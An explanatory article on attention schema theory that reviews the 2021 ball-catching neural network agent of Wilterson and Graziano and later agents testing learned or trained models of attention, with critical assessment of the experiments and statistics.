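# The attention schema neural network agent of 2021

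## Attention schema theory and the reason for testing it in an artificial agent

Attention schema theory (AST) is a theory of consciousness first proposed in 2011 by the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues. According to AST, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, an "attention schema", which helps it control attention and leads people to believe they have subjective awareness. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested the claim about control on a small computer program that had to catch a falling ball. The program did far better when it had a map of where its attention was.

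### Attention, the body and the attention schema

A brain takes in far more information than it can process in depth. Selective attention is how it processes a few items deeply and the rest only a little. Graziano works from the biased competition account, in which signals in the brain compete for strength and the winners have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. When someone attends to an apple on a table, the visual signal of the apple outcompetes those of the plate and the window behind it.

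Psychologists often picture visual attention as a spotlight that moves over a scene and makes signals within it stand out more clearly from noise. People can look at one place and attend to another. Attention is called exogenous when a stimulus such as a sudden flash draws it, and endogenous when a person directs it to suit a goal, such as finding a friend in a crowd. This division is a little too neat, and Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, sympathize with researchers who point to effects that fit neither category.

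The attention schema is analogous to the body schema, the brain's internal model of the body. The body schema describes the body's shape, how its joints work and where the limbs are now. It also predicts where the limbs will be a moment from now and what a given command to the muscles will do. When the body schema is wrong, you can still move, but with less control. If you leave your left hand under a table for a few minutes and then try to point to it from above, you will probably miss. If something nudges your arm towards a cup and the body schema does not register the nudge, you reach too far and may knock the cup over. The body schema is also sparse. It leaves out muscle fibres and the points where tendons attach, because nobody needs such details to move an arm.

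An attention schema would have the same two parts: a descriptive model of where attention is now, and a predictive model of how attention is likely to shift and what will follow when it does, for instance that a person will remember an attended object and may act on it. Wilterson and Graziano remark that movement researchers have used the idea of a body model for more than a century, while attention researchers have mostly not used a comparable idea.

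AST makes one claim about control and another about belief. The first is that a brain directs its attention from within better if it has a model of that attention. The second is that this model leads people to believe they have a non-physical awareness. Suppose a woman is attending to an apple. Graziano and Webb propose that her brain links a model of the apple, a model of herself, and a model of the attention that connects the two. When someone asks her about the apple, she draws on the model of the apple. When someone asks about her mental relation to it, she can draw only on the attention schema, which leaves out neurons, synapses and competing signals. The schema roughly describes something inside her that takes hold of the apple and enables her to react to it, by no visible means, so she reports a non-physical awareness of the apple.

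In *The Attention Schema Theory: A Foundation for Engineering Artificial Consciousness*, Graziano (2017) describes a robot that has models of an apple and of its own body. The robot could report that its hand was holding the apple, but it would have no information for answering whether it was conscious of the apple. If it also had an attention schema, it could report a mental grasp of the apple and, when questioned further, would describe that grasp as having no physical properties. Colour perception is a milder example of the same simplification, since the visual system reduces the complicated spectrum of light reflected by an apple to "red". In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) prefers to call such a representation a "caricature" because it is a distorted picture of something real, which for the attention schema is attention.

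Either claim could be true without the other. A model of attention might improve control in an animal or machine that has no beliefs about itself, and people might believe they are aware because of an internal model that does not improve control.

### Does a good controller need a model?

The argument for the claim about control comes from engineering. Wilterson and Graziano describe it as a general principle that any good controller requires a model of the thing it controls, and Graziano and Webb think it "almost certain" on such grounds that the brain has an attention schema. Conant and Ashby (1970) gave the classic statement of the principle, a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but the theorem is a good deal weaker than the title suggests.

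Let S be the possible states of a system, R the possible actions of a regulator, and Z the outcomes, with a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every pair of state and action. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure the variation by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

A regulator, for their purposes, is a set of probabilities p(R|S): how often it takes each action in each state.

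In any one state, every action an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. If two actions led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability towards the action with the more common outcome would make the outcome frequencies more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. The regulator therefore needs only one action for each state. Dropping the others leaves a function h from S to R, which is the "model".

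Conant and Ashby's theorem does not require the regulator to contain a representation of the system that is distinguishable from its rule of action. A list of the form "in this state, do that" counts as a model. So does a regulator that does the same thing in every state, if that is the best policy, because a constant function is still a function. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that equally good regulators may fail to be models, though only by being "unnecessarily complex", and that a designer may build the model explicitly or it may develop as the regulator improves. In their abstract, however, they state that making a model is "necessary" and extend the conclusion to the living brain. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the paper's title and summary are the most misleading he has seen in a maths paper.

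Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point to apparent counterexamples from artificial life, where researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no evident model. Virgo and colleagues keep the principle by redefining "model". They prove that whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within some acceptable set of states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as sensory input arrives. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

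AST requires more than either theorem provides. Its claim about belief is unsupported unless the attention schema is a distinct body of information about attention that reasoning and speech can access. A brain whose knowledge of its attention was scattered through its habits of response could satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem and still leave its owner with nothing to report.

A separate model of attention might plausibly make control of attention more accurate or easier to learn. Graziano and Webb give the example of reaching for an object. A person could try out muscle forces and repeat whatever worked, or could work out how forces relate to movements and plan from that. Experiments are needed to show whether the second method helps with attention, and by how much.

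### Attention without awareness in people

Before 2021 the experiments were on people, and they relied on cases of attention without awareness, in which a stimulus draws a person's attention but the person reports having seen nothing. If awareness of a stimulus is the brain's model of attention to it, as AST proposes, then that model is missing in these cases. Exogenous attention should still work, much as a push can move an arm that its owner cannot feel, but endogenous control of attention should be worse.

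An experiment by McCormick, which Graziano and Webb review, shows the idea at its simplest. A cue on one side of the screen meant that the target would probably appear on the other side. People could shift their attention to the other side when they saw the cue, but when they did not see it, their attention stayed where the cue had been.

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, measured attention over time. They flashed a white spot to the left or right for about 50 milliseconds, then showed a ring-shaped mask either at once or after a 50-millisecond gap. Participants reported seeing the spot on 80 per cent of trials with the gap and 30 per cent without it. A tilted line then appeared on one side, and participants reported its tilt as fast as they could. Faster answers when the line was on the same side as the spot meant that the spot had drawn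 attention. Among 75 participants, the total amount of attention did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but its stability did. Attention held roughly steady over the first 600 milliseconds when participants were aware of the spot, but fluctuated when they were not, at one point rising above its level in the aware condition. In 75 new participants, who did not have to report on the spot and so had no reason to attend to it, attention to a visible spot dropped below zero after about half a second, a well-known effect in which people briefly avoid attending to a place they have just attended to. The dip did not appear when the mask hid the spot.

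Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues tested endogenous control more directly in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* (2020). In their task a ring appeared briefly, and half a second later a target appeared at the same place or just to one side. For each participant, the target appeared more often on one side, in 70 per cent of trials. Participants who saw the ring but were unaware of this pattern still learned it, and answered about 10 milliseconds faster when the target appeared on the more frequent side. When the experimenters made the ring invisible, it still drew attention to its own location, but the advantage for the more frequent side shrank to about 4 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. Another group completed 600 trials with the invisible ring and showed an advantage of nearly 11 milliseconds in the last hundred, so they did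 develop the ability, but slowly. Wilterson and colleagues speculate that people have a fast way of learning that uses a model, and a slow one that does not.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. Wilterson and colleagues tested each effect against zero, but finding that one effect passes this test and the other fails does not establish that the two differ. Based on the published means and standard errors, the difference between the two effects (10 and 4 milliseconds) is about 6.7 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 5.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

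A larger sample would fix that, but not the main problem, which is that nobody in these studies measured or removed an attention schema. The experimenters removed awareness of a cue. Because AST equates a loss of awareness with a failure of the schema, they inferred that the schema had failed. They therefore had to assume the claim about belief to test the claim about control.

To remove awareness, the experimenters also had to change the stimulus, altering the timing of the mask in 2016 and the colour of the ring in 2020. A weaker visual signal could have impaired both awareness and control of attention without involving a model of attention. Webb and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that a weaker signal should have reduced attention overall, and they found no such drop. They also ran an experiment without masks, in which 26 people sometimes saw a faint dot and sometimes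 missed it. The contrast of the dot affected attention more when they missed it, as AST predicts. But the experimenters did not manipulate awareness in this case, so the correlation does not establish cause. Both teams write that their results leave other explanations open.

### Why a learning agent

In an artificial agent, an experimenter can add or remove a model of attention and leave everything else unchanged. Van den Boogaard, Treur and Turpijn (2017), in *A neurologically inspired network model for Graziano's attention schema theory for consciousness*, had already simulated AST on a computer. They used a network of causally connected states to model a hunter who imagines a prey to catch and, shortly afterwards, a predator to avoid. The simulated hunter controlled its attention less well when it attended without awareness, and also when stimuli alone drove its attention, without influence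 from goals. Both results matched the theory. But the modellers had based the network on the theory, so the match mostly suggests that AST is coherent enough to simulate. It is poor evidence that a controller which began without such a design would benefit from a model of attention.

Wilterson and Graziano wanted a network that started out naive and learned from experience, and for this they used reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by reward. At each step the program (the "agent") receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that may be negative. Nobody shows it the right action. In the variant known as Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

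Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between the agent's previous estimate of future reward and its new estimate, which takes r and s′ into account. The number α scales the size of each correction, and γ, between zero and one, gives later rewards less weight.

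An agent that faces only a few situations can keep its estimates in a table, but a grid of 100 pixels, each on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, too many for any table. Deep Q-learning therefore uses a neural network with several layers that takes in the pixels and outputs an estimate for each action. Training adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the method and used it to train networks that played video games at human level or better. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally picks one at random because it might otherwise never discover anything better than its early habits.

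Such a network starts with no information about what its inputs represent or which pixels are next to each other. Wilterson and Graziano could therefore give it a map of its own attention as additional pixels. The map was ready-made and always correct, but the network had to learn how to use it.

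## The 2021 agent: a ball-catching game and three experiments

The game takes place on a grid of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or grey. The ball is a single black pixel that appears in the top row and falls one row per step, so it reaches the bottom row on the tenth step. The agent has to slide a paddle three pixels wide along the bottom row to get it under the ball in time.

This would be easy for an agent with good vision, but Wilterson and Graziano made the agent's vision poor by filling the grid with noise. At every step, each pixel that does not hold the ball has a 50 per cent chance of turning black. The ball's pixel is always black, but in any one frame it looks the same as the forty or so black noise pixels. The only areas free of noise are the bottom row, which shows the paddle, and a movable 3 × 3 square called the attention spotlight. Inside the spotlight, all nine pixels are grey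 unless the ball is there, in which case only the ball's pixel is black.

The spotlight starts on the ball, which simulates exogenous attention. The agent then has to steer the spotlight, as in endogenous control. At each step, the agent moves the spotlight one pixel in any of eight directions and the paddle one pixel left or right.

The agent has to keep watching the ball because the first movement reveals its direction but not where it will turn. The game picks the starting and finishing columns independently and at random. The ball moves diagonally until it is directly above its finishing column, then drops straight down. If it starts in column 2 and finishes in column 6, for example, it moves diagonally for four steps and falls straight for the remaining five.

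The agent gains 0.5 points for every step on which the spotlight covers the ball and loses 0.5 for every step on which it does not. A catch at the end earns 2 points and a miss costs 2, so a perfect game is worth 7. The scores are easier to judge as plain rates. If the spotlight covers the ball on k of the ten steps, the tracking score is

0.5k − 0.5(10 − k) = k − 5,

and if the agent catches the ball in a fraction p of its games, its average catching score is

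2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

A paddle placed without regard to the ball covers three of ten equally likely columns, so it catches 30 per cent of balls, for an average score of −0.8.

### The schema array

The agent also received a second grid of 10 × 10 pixels, the schema array. It showed the spotlight's current position as a 3 × 3 black square on a grey background, without noise. The array gave no information about the ball, not even whether the ball was inside the spotlight.

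The game program, not the agent, redrew this map at each step. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) call it "hard-wired" in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*. The notes to Wilterson and Graziano's published data, *The Attention Schema Theory in an Artificial Neural Network Agent* (2021), call it "secondary information" about the spotlight's location. The agent also received a ready-made picture of the paddle, and Wilterson and Graziano compare that picture to the descriptive part of the body schema.

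To use the map, the agent had to learn that the second hundred pixels were related to the first hundred, and that its own actions moved the black square.

The schema array is only a descriptive model. It shows where the spotlight is, and the agent's memory shows where the spotlight has been, but neither shows where it will go next or that vision is clearer inside it. Wilterson and Graziano argue that an agent that plays well must also have learned some of these relationships, and therefore has a predictive model "implicit" in the strengths of its network's connections. They infer this from the agent's performance and do not report looking for such a model inside the network. The predictive model may be a model only in the weak sense of Conant and Ashby's theorem, in which a good enough rule for choosing actions counts as a model.

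### Memory, network and training

A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the agent had a short-term memory. The memory was empty at the start of each game and gained one frame per step. Each frame contained the 200 pixels of both grids, and the memory had room for ten frames, so the network had 2,000 inputs. The memory stored what the agent had seen but not the moves it had chosen. Without a working schema array, the agent therefore had to work out from the noisy frames where it had sent the spotlight, which it could otherwise read directly from the array.

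The network was small, with three fully connected layers of 200 units, meaning that every unit received every output of the layer before. The agent learned by deep Q-learning and chose a random action about one time in five during training.

The agent trained for 1,500 rounds of 100 games, or 150,000 games in all. After each round it played 200 test games without learning from them. Half measured tracking and half measured catching, and Wilterson and Graziano switched off some part of the agent for fifty of the games in each half. They repeated the procedure five times for each experiment, with new random connection strengths each time.

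The five runs gave very similar results. Wilterson and Graziano put the probability of a chance difference between the untrained and trained agent at less than one in ten billion, and they saw no need for further significance tests. The agreement between runs shows that this design behaves reliably, but it doesn't show how a different network or game would turn out.

### Switching off the spotlight

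The first experiment checked that the agent could learn the game and that it used the spotlight to play it. By the end of training, the intact agent scored about 3.5 of a possible 5 for tracking and about 0.8 of a possible 2 for catching. This means it kept the spotlight on the ball for 8.5 steps out of ten and caught 70 per cent of the balls, which is well above chance but short of mastery.

Wilterson and Graziano then tested the trained agent with noise inside the spotlight as well as outside. The agent could still move the spotlight, and the schema array still showed its position, but the spotlight no longer made anything clearer. Both scores fell far below those of the intact agent, but the tracking score stayed above zero, which means the spotlight was on the ball more than half the time.

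An agent with such poor vision can still track the ball fairly well. It has a weak clue, because the ball's pixel is black on every frame and the others are black on only half of them. It can also learn that the ball always falls, so the spotlight should move down at every step. Wilterson and Graziano mention this second strategy without estimating its score, but the score can be calculated. Over the hundred equally likely pairs of starting and finishing columns, a spotlight that moves straight down covers the ball for about 4.5 steps out of ten, a score of roughly −0.5. It does this well because it starts on the ball and some balls fall nearly straight. A tracking score a little above zero is therefore only slightly better than that of an agent that sees nothing.

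Wilterson and Graziano also tested whether the spotlight helped only because it reduced the total amount of noise. Among nine noisy pixels, four or five are black on average, and the spotlight turns those grey. In this test, they instead removed five noise pixels at random from the whole field. The tracking score peaked at about 0.5, or 5.5 steps out of ten, much the same as with the spotlight switched off. So the agent benefited from having one completely clear area that it could move, rather than from a slight reduction in overall noise.

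### Switching off the schema array

In the second experiment, the agent again trained with everything working. In half of the test games, Wilterson and Graziano turned every pixel of the schema array grey but left the spotlight alone. The agent could still move the spotlight and see inside it as clearly as before, but it no longer had the map. Its tracking became much worse, and its catching also got worse. The paper shows the sizes of these drops as learning curves but does not give numbers for them in the text.

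This result shows that the trained agent used the map, but it is weak evidence that a controller of attention needs a model. During training, the array had contained a black square on every frame of every game. The network had adjusted its connections to that and had never received an entirely grey array. Almost any network will do worse if you blank out an input it has come to depend on, even if it could have learned the task without that input.

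The third experiment, which Wilterson and Graziano call the central one, avoids this problem. The schema array was grey in every game, from the first training game to the last test, so the agent could never learn to depend on it. The network still had the hundred inputs for the array, so it was the same size as before. After the same 150,000 games, this agent reached a tracking score of about 0.4, compared with 3.5 for the agent with the map. Its spotlight was on the ball for 5.4 steps out of ten instead of 8.5. That is less than one step more than a spotlight that moves blindly downwards.

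The agent had learned something from what it saw, because its scores dropped further when Wilterson and Graziano also filled the spotlight with noise. But it was poor at catching the ball whether or not the spotlight worked. With this network and this amount of training, the agent could play the game fairly well with the map but could barely play without it.

### Did the agent without the map have enough information?

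Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agent was not bound to fail the third experiment, because it could in principle have found its spotlight and steered by it. The visual field already contains "complete information" about the spotlight's position, since the spotlight is a clear patch in a noisy field. They add that a hundred extra inputs might even have made learning harder for such a small network, so only an experiment could settle whether the map would help.

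The second point is not very persuasive, since a noise-free and always correct signal about the thing the agent has to steer is unlikely to be a handicap. The first depends on how easy the clear patch is to find, and Wilterson and Graziano give no figures for this. A rough calculation suggests that the patch is hard to find in a single frame and much easier over several.

Nine pixels of pure noise are all grey with a probability of 1 in 512, so an empty spotlight would stand out well. But a spotlight that is doing its job has the ball in it and therefore contains one black pixel. The agent has to look for squares with at most one black pixel, and noise produces these with a probability of 10 in 512. There are some 60 other places on the grid where such a square could be. On average, then, each frame should contain about

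60 × 10/512 ≈ 1.2

false spotlights as well as the real one. The true number is higher, because squares that overlap the spotlight share some of its clear pixels. A square one pixel to the side has six pixels in common with it, and the remaining three are all grey one time in eight. From one frame alone, the agent would usually have to choose between two or more candidates.

A measurement from a later version of the game is consistent with this. Piefke and colleagues re-ran the game at several noise levels with a different kind of agent, and trained a separate network to locate the spotlight from the visual field alone. With 50 per cent noise, the network was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing among the 64 possible positions. The field therefore holds a lot of information about the spotlight, but a single frame often isn't enough to locate it.

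The 2021 agent, however, had a memory of up to ten frames. The noise changes completely at every step, while the real spotlight persists and moves by one pixel. A false spotlight can pass for the real one only if another appears right next to it in the following frame, and away from the real spotlight the chance of that is about one in six. Within three frames nearly all such false sequences have ended, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly a pixel or two around the true position. Wilterson and Graziano are right that the agent had enough information to do far better than it did, though "complete" slightly overstates it.

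To use that information, the agent would have had to discover from rewards alone that a clear square exists, that it can be anywhere on the grid, and that comparing several frames will separate it from chance gaps in the noise. It would have had up to 2,000 inputs and no information about which pixels were neighbours. The schema array makes the problem far simpler because, above the paddle's row, only the ball can be black in both grids at the same position. The agent just has to compare each pixel with its counterpart in the other grid, which is easy for a small network to learn.

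This also makes the result harder to interpret. The map helps the agent decide where to move the spotlight, as attention schema theory predicts, but it also marks the nine pixels that the agent can trust. Knowing which pixels to trust would help even an agent that only moved the paddle and had no control over the spotlight. The three experiments do not separate these two benefits. A further experiment could do so by having the program steer the spotlight perfectly and measuring how much the map still improved catching.

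Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that their spotlight is much simpler than human attention, which has blurred edges, varies in strength and can be directed at sounds, memories and thoughts. A schema for human attention would therefore have to be more complex. They also accept that the agent without the map might have caught up with much more training, or with more units or layers. They claim that a schema makes attention drastically easier to control, but not that every agent without one would fail.

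## Later agents: can the schema be learned?

The 2021 agent received a ready-made, always correct map of its attention spotlight and only had to learn to use it. A brain receives no such map from outside, so if it has an attention schema, it must build one. Piefke and colleagues used the ball-catching game to test whether an artificial agent would do the same.

### A square the agent could move

The later agent still has the second grid with the black 3 × 3 square on it, but the square no longer follows the spotlight automatically. The two start each game in the same position, and then the agent moves them separately. The reward does not depend on where the square goes, so the agent could use it to keep track of the spotlight, use it for something else or ignore it.

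This agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which one network, the actor, chooses the actions and another, the critic, estimates future reward. Both had 1,000 units per layer, five times as many as the 2021 network. Because the agent now had a third thing to move, Piefke and colleagues simplified the moves by letting the spotlight and the square each go only down, down-left or down-right. This restricted the agent little, because the ball falls one row at every step. To save computation, they also removed the agent's memory, so it saw only one frame at a time.

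The best possible tracking score in this version is 4, for eight scored steps, and the best catching score is still 2. The scores below are from 2,000 new games with 50 per cent noise, and the steps and catches are calculated from them.

| Condition | Tracking score | Steps on the ball (of 8) | Catching score | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movable square | 3.74 | 7.7 | 1.73 | 93% |
| Supplied schema | 3.73 | 7.7 | 1.77 | 94% |
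| Square's moves randomized after training | 0.93 | 4.9 | −0.03 | 49% |
| Second grid removed after training | −0.82 | 3.2 | −0.89 | 28% |
| Trained without the second grid | −0.39 | 3.6 | −0.84 | 29% |

The agent with the movable square did as well as the one with a supplied schema, so it did not need a correct map from its designers. The agent that trained without the second grid learned almost nothing. It caught about as many balls as a paddle placed without regard to the ball, and its spotlight did no better than one that moves straight down. Such a spotlight would cover the ball for between 3.2 and 3.9 of the eight steps, depending on when scoring starts.

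Removing the grid after training has the same flaw as greying out the schema array in 2021, because the agent had never played without it. Piefke and colleagues therefore prefer to randomize the square's moves. But that is also a situation the agent never trained for. It has learned to rely on the square, and now the square misleads it. Training without the grid is the fairer comparison, although that agent never reached the standard at which the others stopped training, a total reward above 5.95 out of 6. (The agent with the movable square did reach it, yet its two scores in the table add up to only about 5.5. The paper does not explain the gap.)

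### What did the square record?

Piefke and colleagues count the second grid as an attention schema if it contains information about where the spotlight is. To check, they trained a separate network to work out the spotlight's position from that grid alone. The network was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing.

That comparison overstates how much the agent had learned. When the square moved at random, the network was still right 40 per cent of the time, because the square and the spotlight start in the same place and both drop one row per step. The agent's learning therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points rather than 60.

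Those points were still useful. Adding the second grid to the noisy visual field raised the success rate from 60 to 81 per cent. The square was often in a different column from the spotlight, so it gave the agent a hint to combine with what it saw, rather than a copy of the spotlight's position. Piefke and colleagues suggest that if awareness draws on an attention schema, people too may be aware of only part of what their attention is doing.

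A more awkward problem is that the decoding test cannot distinguish a record of the spotlight from a record of the ball. The trained agent kept its spotlight on the ball for 97 per cent of the steps, so anything that marks the ball's position also marks the spotlight's, to within about a pixel. A square that marked roughly where the ball had last been would pass the test and help the agent play, but it would be a model of the ball, not of attention. One way to tell the two apart would be to push the spotlight off the ball and see which one the square follows.

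The lack of memory makes this worry more serious. The square stays where the agent puts it, so an agent without a memory can use the square as its memory. The 2021 agent could in principle have used earlier frames to locate its spotlight, but the later agent had no earlier frames to use when it trained without the second grid. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence that attention is hard to control without a schema. Piefke and colleagues expect that a memory or a larger network might make the schema less useful.

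### When a schema is worth having

They also trained agents at other noise levels, from none to 100 per cent, and measured how many points each agent lost when the square moved at random. Agents trained at 50 per cent noise lost the most, and the loss was smaller at lower and higher levels.

At 100 per cent noise, every pixel outside the spotlight is black, so the agent can see where the spotlight is. With no noise the spotlight is invisible, but the ball is visible, and a spotlight that has kept up with it must be nearby. At noise levels in between, the agent can easily mistake a chance gap in the noise for its spotlight, so an independent hint helps most. The decoding results fit this explanation only roughly, because the second grid added most to the visual field at 25 per cent noise, not 50. It is still sensible to think that a separate record of attention helps when the agent's senses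 do not already show where its attention is.

It is unclear whether people are in that position. In the brain, attention suppresses signals from outside its spotlight. Piefke and colleagues note that this could make the spotlight easier to locate, but that conspicuous distractions in real scenes could make it harder.

At 100 per cent noise, the square still carried information about the spotlight, even though randomizing the square's moves hardly hurt the agent. An experimenter may therefore be able to decode information that the agent doesn't need. Some relation between the square and the spotlight is likely even then, because one network moves both based on the same picture.

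These results come from one trained agent per noise level. The published error margins describe variation between games, not between training runs, so an unlucky run could have changed the shape of the curve. The designers also gave the agent a single square of exactly the spotlight's size, which started in the right place and could move only as the spotlight moved. The agent therefore had to learn where to put the square, but did not have to discover that its attention has a position and a size. Piefke and colleagues propose giving a future agent an unstructured resource to see whether a schema still emerges.

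### Training a network to predict its own attention

A designer can also train the schema directly, by rewarding a network for predicting its own attention. This falls between supplying the schema and letting it emerge. A supplied schema is correct by construction, so experimenters only need to test whether the agent uses it. If the schema is left to emerge, it could contain anything, so they have to look for it. A network trained to predict its attention has to learn the content, but finding a model of attention in it would not be surprising, because the designers trained it to form one. The open question is whether the model improves anything besides those predictions.

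Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, built such a network. Its attention is of the kind used in transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. The network divides what the agent sees into patches and computes a key and a value for each. It compares a query with the keys and uses the match to weight the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

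Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Attention is spread across the patches rather than confined to a single spotlight, and a patch with a larger weight has more influence on what the agent does next.

They added a recurrent network to this design. The network carries information from one time step to the next. It models attention by learning to predict the attention mechanism's final output, with the squared difference between prediction and output as its error. It also controls attention by producing a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the attention scores and switches some of them off.

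Liu and colleagues compared this design with four others. One had attention but no extra module. In the other three, the module came before attention, came after it, or worked alongside it without controlling it. The researchers trained groups of agents on two cooperative games. In GhostRun, the agents try to keep randomly moving ghosts out of view, and every agent loses a point for each ghost that any agent can see. In MazeCleaners, two agents clean a maze together as fast as they can.

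The attention schema design did best in GhostRun over ten training runs, including when tested in surroundings that differed from those in training. Liu and colleagues give the scores only as plots. They call the advantage "marginal" and the results preliminary.

They then tested four variants of the winning design. The first had no mask, the second applied the mask to the agent's actions, and the third applied it to the output of attention instead of the attention scores. The fourth fed the predicted attention to the part of the network that chooses actions. In GhostRun the original design and the fourth variant did best, and in MazeCleaners the original did best. This is modest evidence that the module helps most when it acts on attention itself, as AST would suggest.

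The 2021 agent played alone, whereas these games require agents to cooperate. AST holds that people use the same machinery to model their own attention and other people's, so a schema should also help agents work together. But a cooperative game does not by itself test this, because an agent that controlled its own attention better would probably avoid more ghosts whether or not it understood its teammates. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the module can represent another agent's attention.

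### Can one network judge another's attention?

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, addressed that question with an adapted version of the same architecture. They first trained networks, some with an attention schema and some without, to sort images into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. For the networks with a schema, predicting their own attention counted for 5 per cent of the training objective and sorting images for the other 95.

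Each network could then serve as a "sender" or a "receiver". Farrell and colleagues recorded the sender's attention scores as it looked at images, and scrambled half of the recordings. The receiver had to learn to tell which ones were scrambled. The researchers froze everything in the receiver except its final layers, so it had to rely mostly on what it had learned from sorting images and, if it had a schema, from predicting its own attention. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, and each figure below is an average of 27 measurements.

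| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the sender made far more difference than one in the receiver. The receiver's schema added about 10 percentage points when the sender also had one, but only 1.8 when it did not, which is about the size of the standard error. So a network with a schema was better at judging the attention of networks built like itself, but there is little sign that it could judge attention in general.

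Farrell and colleagues think that a schema makes the sender easier to read because a network that has to predict itself becomes more predictable. They draw on *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024), which trained image and text classifiers to predict some of their own internal activity as a side task. The classifiers became simpler by two measures, the spread of the weights in the final layer and an estimate of the network's effective number of parameters, but they were no more accurate at recognizing handwritten digits. They predicted their activity in general, not their attention, and the experiment involved no other agents.

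The mask is another possible explanation. Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention scores of networks with a schema after the mask had set some of them to zero, while the ordinary networks had no mask. Scrambling may be easier to spot in a pattern with many zeros in particular places, which could explain the result without self-prediction. A sender with a mask but no training in prediction would distinguish between the two explanations, but the study did not include one.

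Farrell and colleagues also tested whether a schema improved performance on other tasks. Networks with and without one sorted images about equally well, and did about equally well on a second image task after retraining. The researchers conclude that the benefit is specific to judging attention. They rightly advise caution about these null results, since they put the power of the two comparisons (the chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed) at 6 and 11 per cent. The results also give no support to AST's claim that a schema helps control attention. Any improvement in control did not help the networks sort images, although the task may have been too easy to show a benefit.

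### Painting a picture together

In their last experiment, two networks coloured in the same image. On each turn, both chose which pixels to paint without knowing what the other was about to choose. They shared a reward

R = 0.5 × n / (1 + 1.7 × m),

where n is the number of newly painted pixels and m the number that both networks chose on that turn. The penalty is steep, since a single overlapping pixel cuts the reward by almost two thirds.

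On average, pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 and overlapped by 54.5 pixels. Mixed pairs earned 1.91 and overlapped by 54.9 pixels, while pairs without a schema earned 1.76 and overlapped by 57.8 pixels. Pairs with two schemas therefore earned 16 per cent more than pairs with none and overlapped about 6 per cent less.

In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema painted few pixels, while its partner painted more and more during training. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema had made the first network easier to predict, so its partner could safely paint more. But a network that paints few pixels also leaves little to collide with, even if it is unpredictable. The researchers did not measure how well either network could predict the other's choices.

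*Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems* (Long and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that knowing where others are attending is useful. It describes agents that infer other agents' attention and adjust their own in response. This information improved the agents' performance in tasks that involved cooperation, competition or both, and they cooperated better with people than the baseline agents did.

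Reviews sometimes do not clearly distinguish control from cooperation. In 2026 Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues wrote in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that attention schemas have consistently improved artificial networks in cooperative tasks. Their evidence included the 2021 agent and the agent with the movable square, but both of these agents played alone.

### A compressed model of attention in a single transformer

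*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) returns to networks that work alone. A module inside a transformer compresses the attention scores by replacing them with the closest matches from a limited, learned set of codes. It then reconstructs the scores from those codes and adds the reconstruction to the original scores. The network trains on its main task and on reconstruction accuracy at the same time. In AST's terms, the module is a simplified descriptive model, since it reproduces the current state of attention and does not forecast the next one.

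The most striking gain was on a pair of tasks with images of three clusters of dots. One task was to determine whether the clusters formed an equilateral triangle, the other whether most of them were in the upper half of the image, and a label named the task to perform. Accuracy rose from 78.7 to 96.7 per cent. Elsewhere the gains were mostly small. Saxena and colleagues tried up to three ways of feeding in the task label, and the best one varied between data sets. On images of eye disease, the best version matched the ordinary transformer's accuracy of about 83.5 per cent, while the other two reached 75.6 and 79.3. When they added the module to the last layer of a small language model, accuracy on one test of textual reasoning rose from 58.7 to 62.4 per cent, but the gains on the other language tests were below one percentage point.

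The module also made the network more resistant to one method of altering images to fool it. Results against another method were mixed, and on one of the four data sets the module made the network less resistant at every strength of attack.

These results are more favourable to a schema than the null result on sorting images, but they do not show that modelling attention caused the improvement. Forcing any signal through a small set of codes tends to remove noise, and the module also adds parameters. Saxena and colleagues compared their network only with transformers that lacked the module. A similar bottleneck in a part of the network unrelated to attention might have worked just as well.

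## The agent in assessments of AI consciousness

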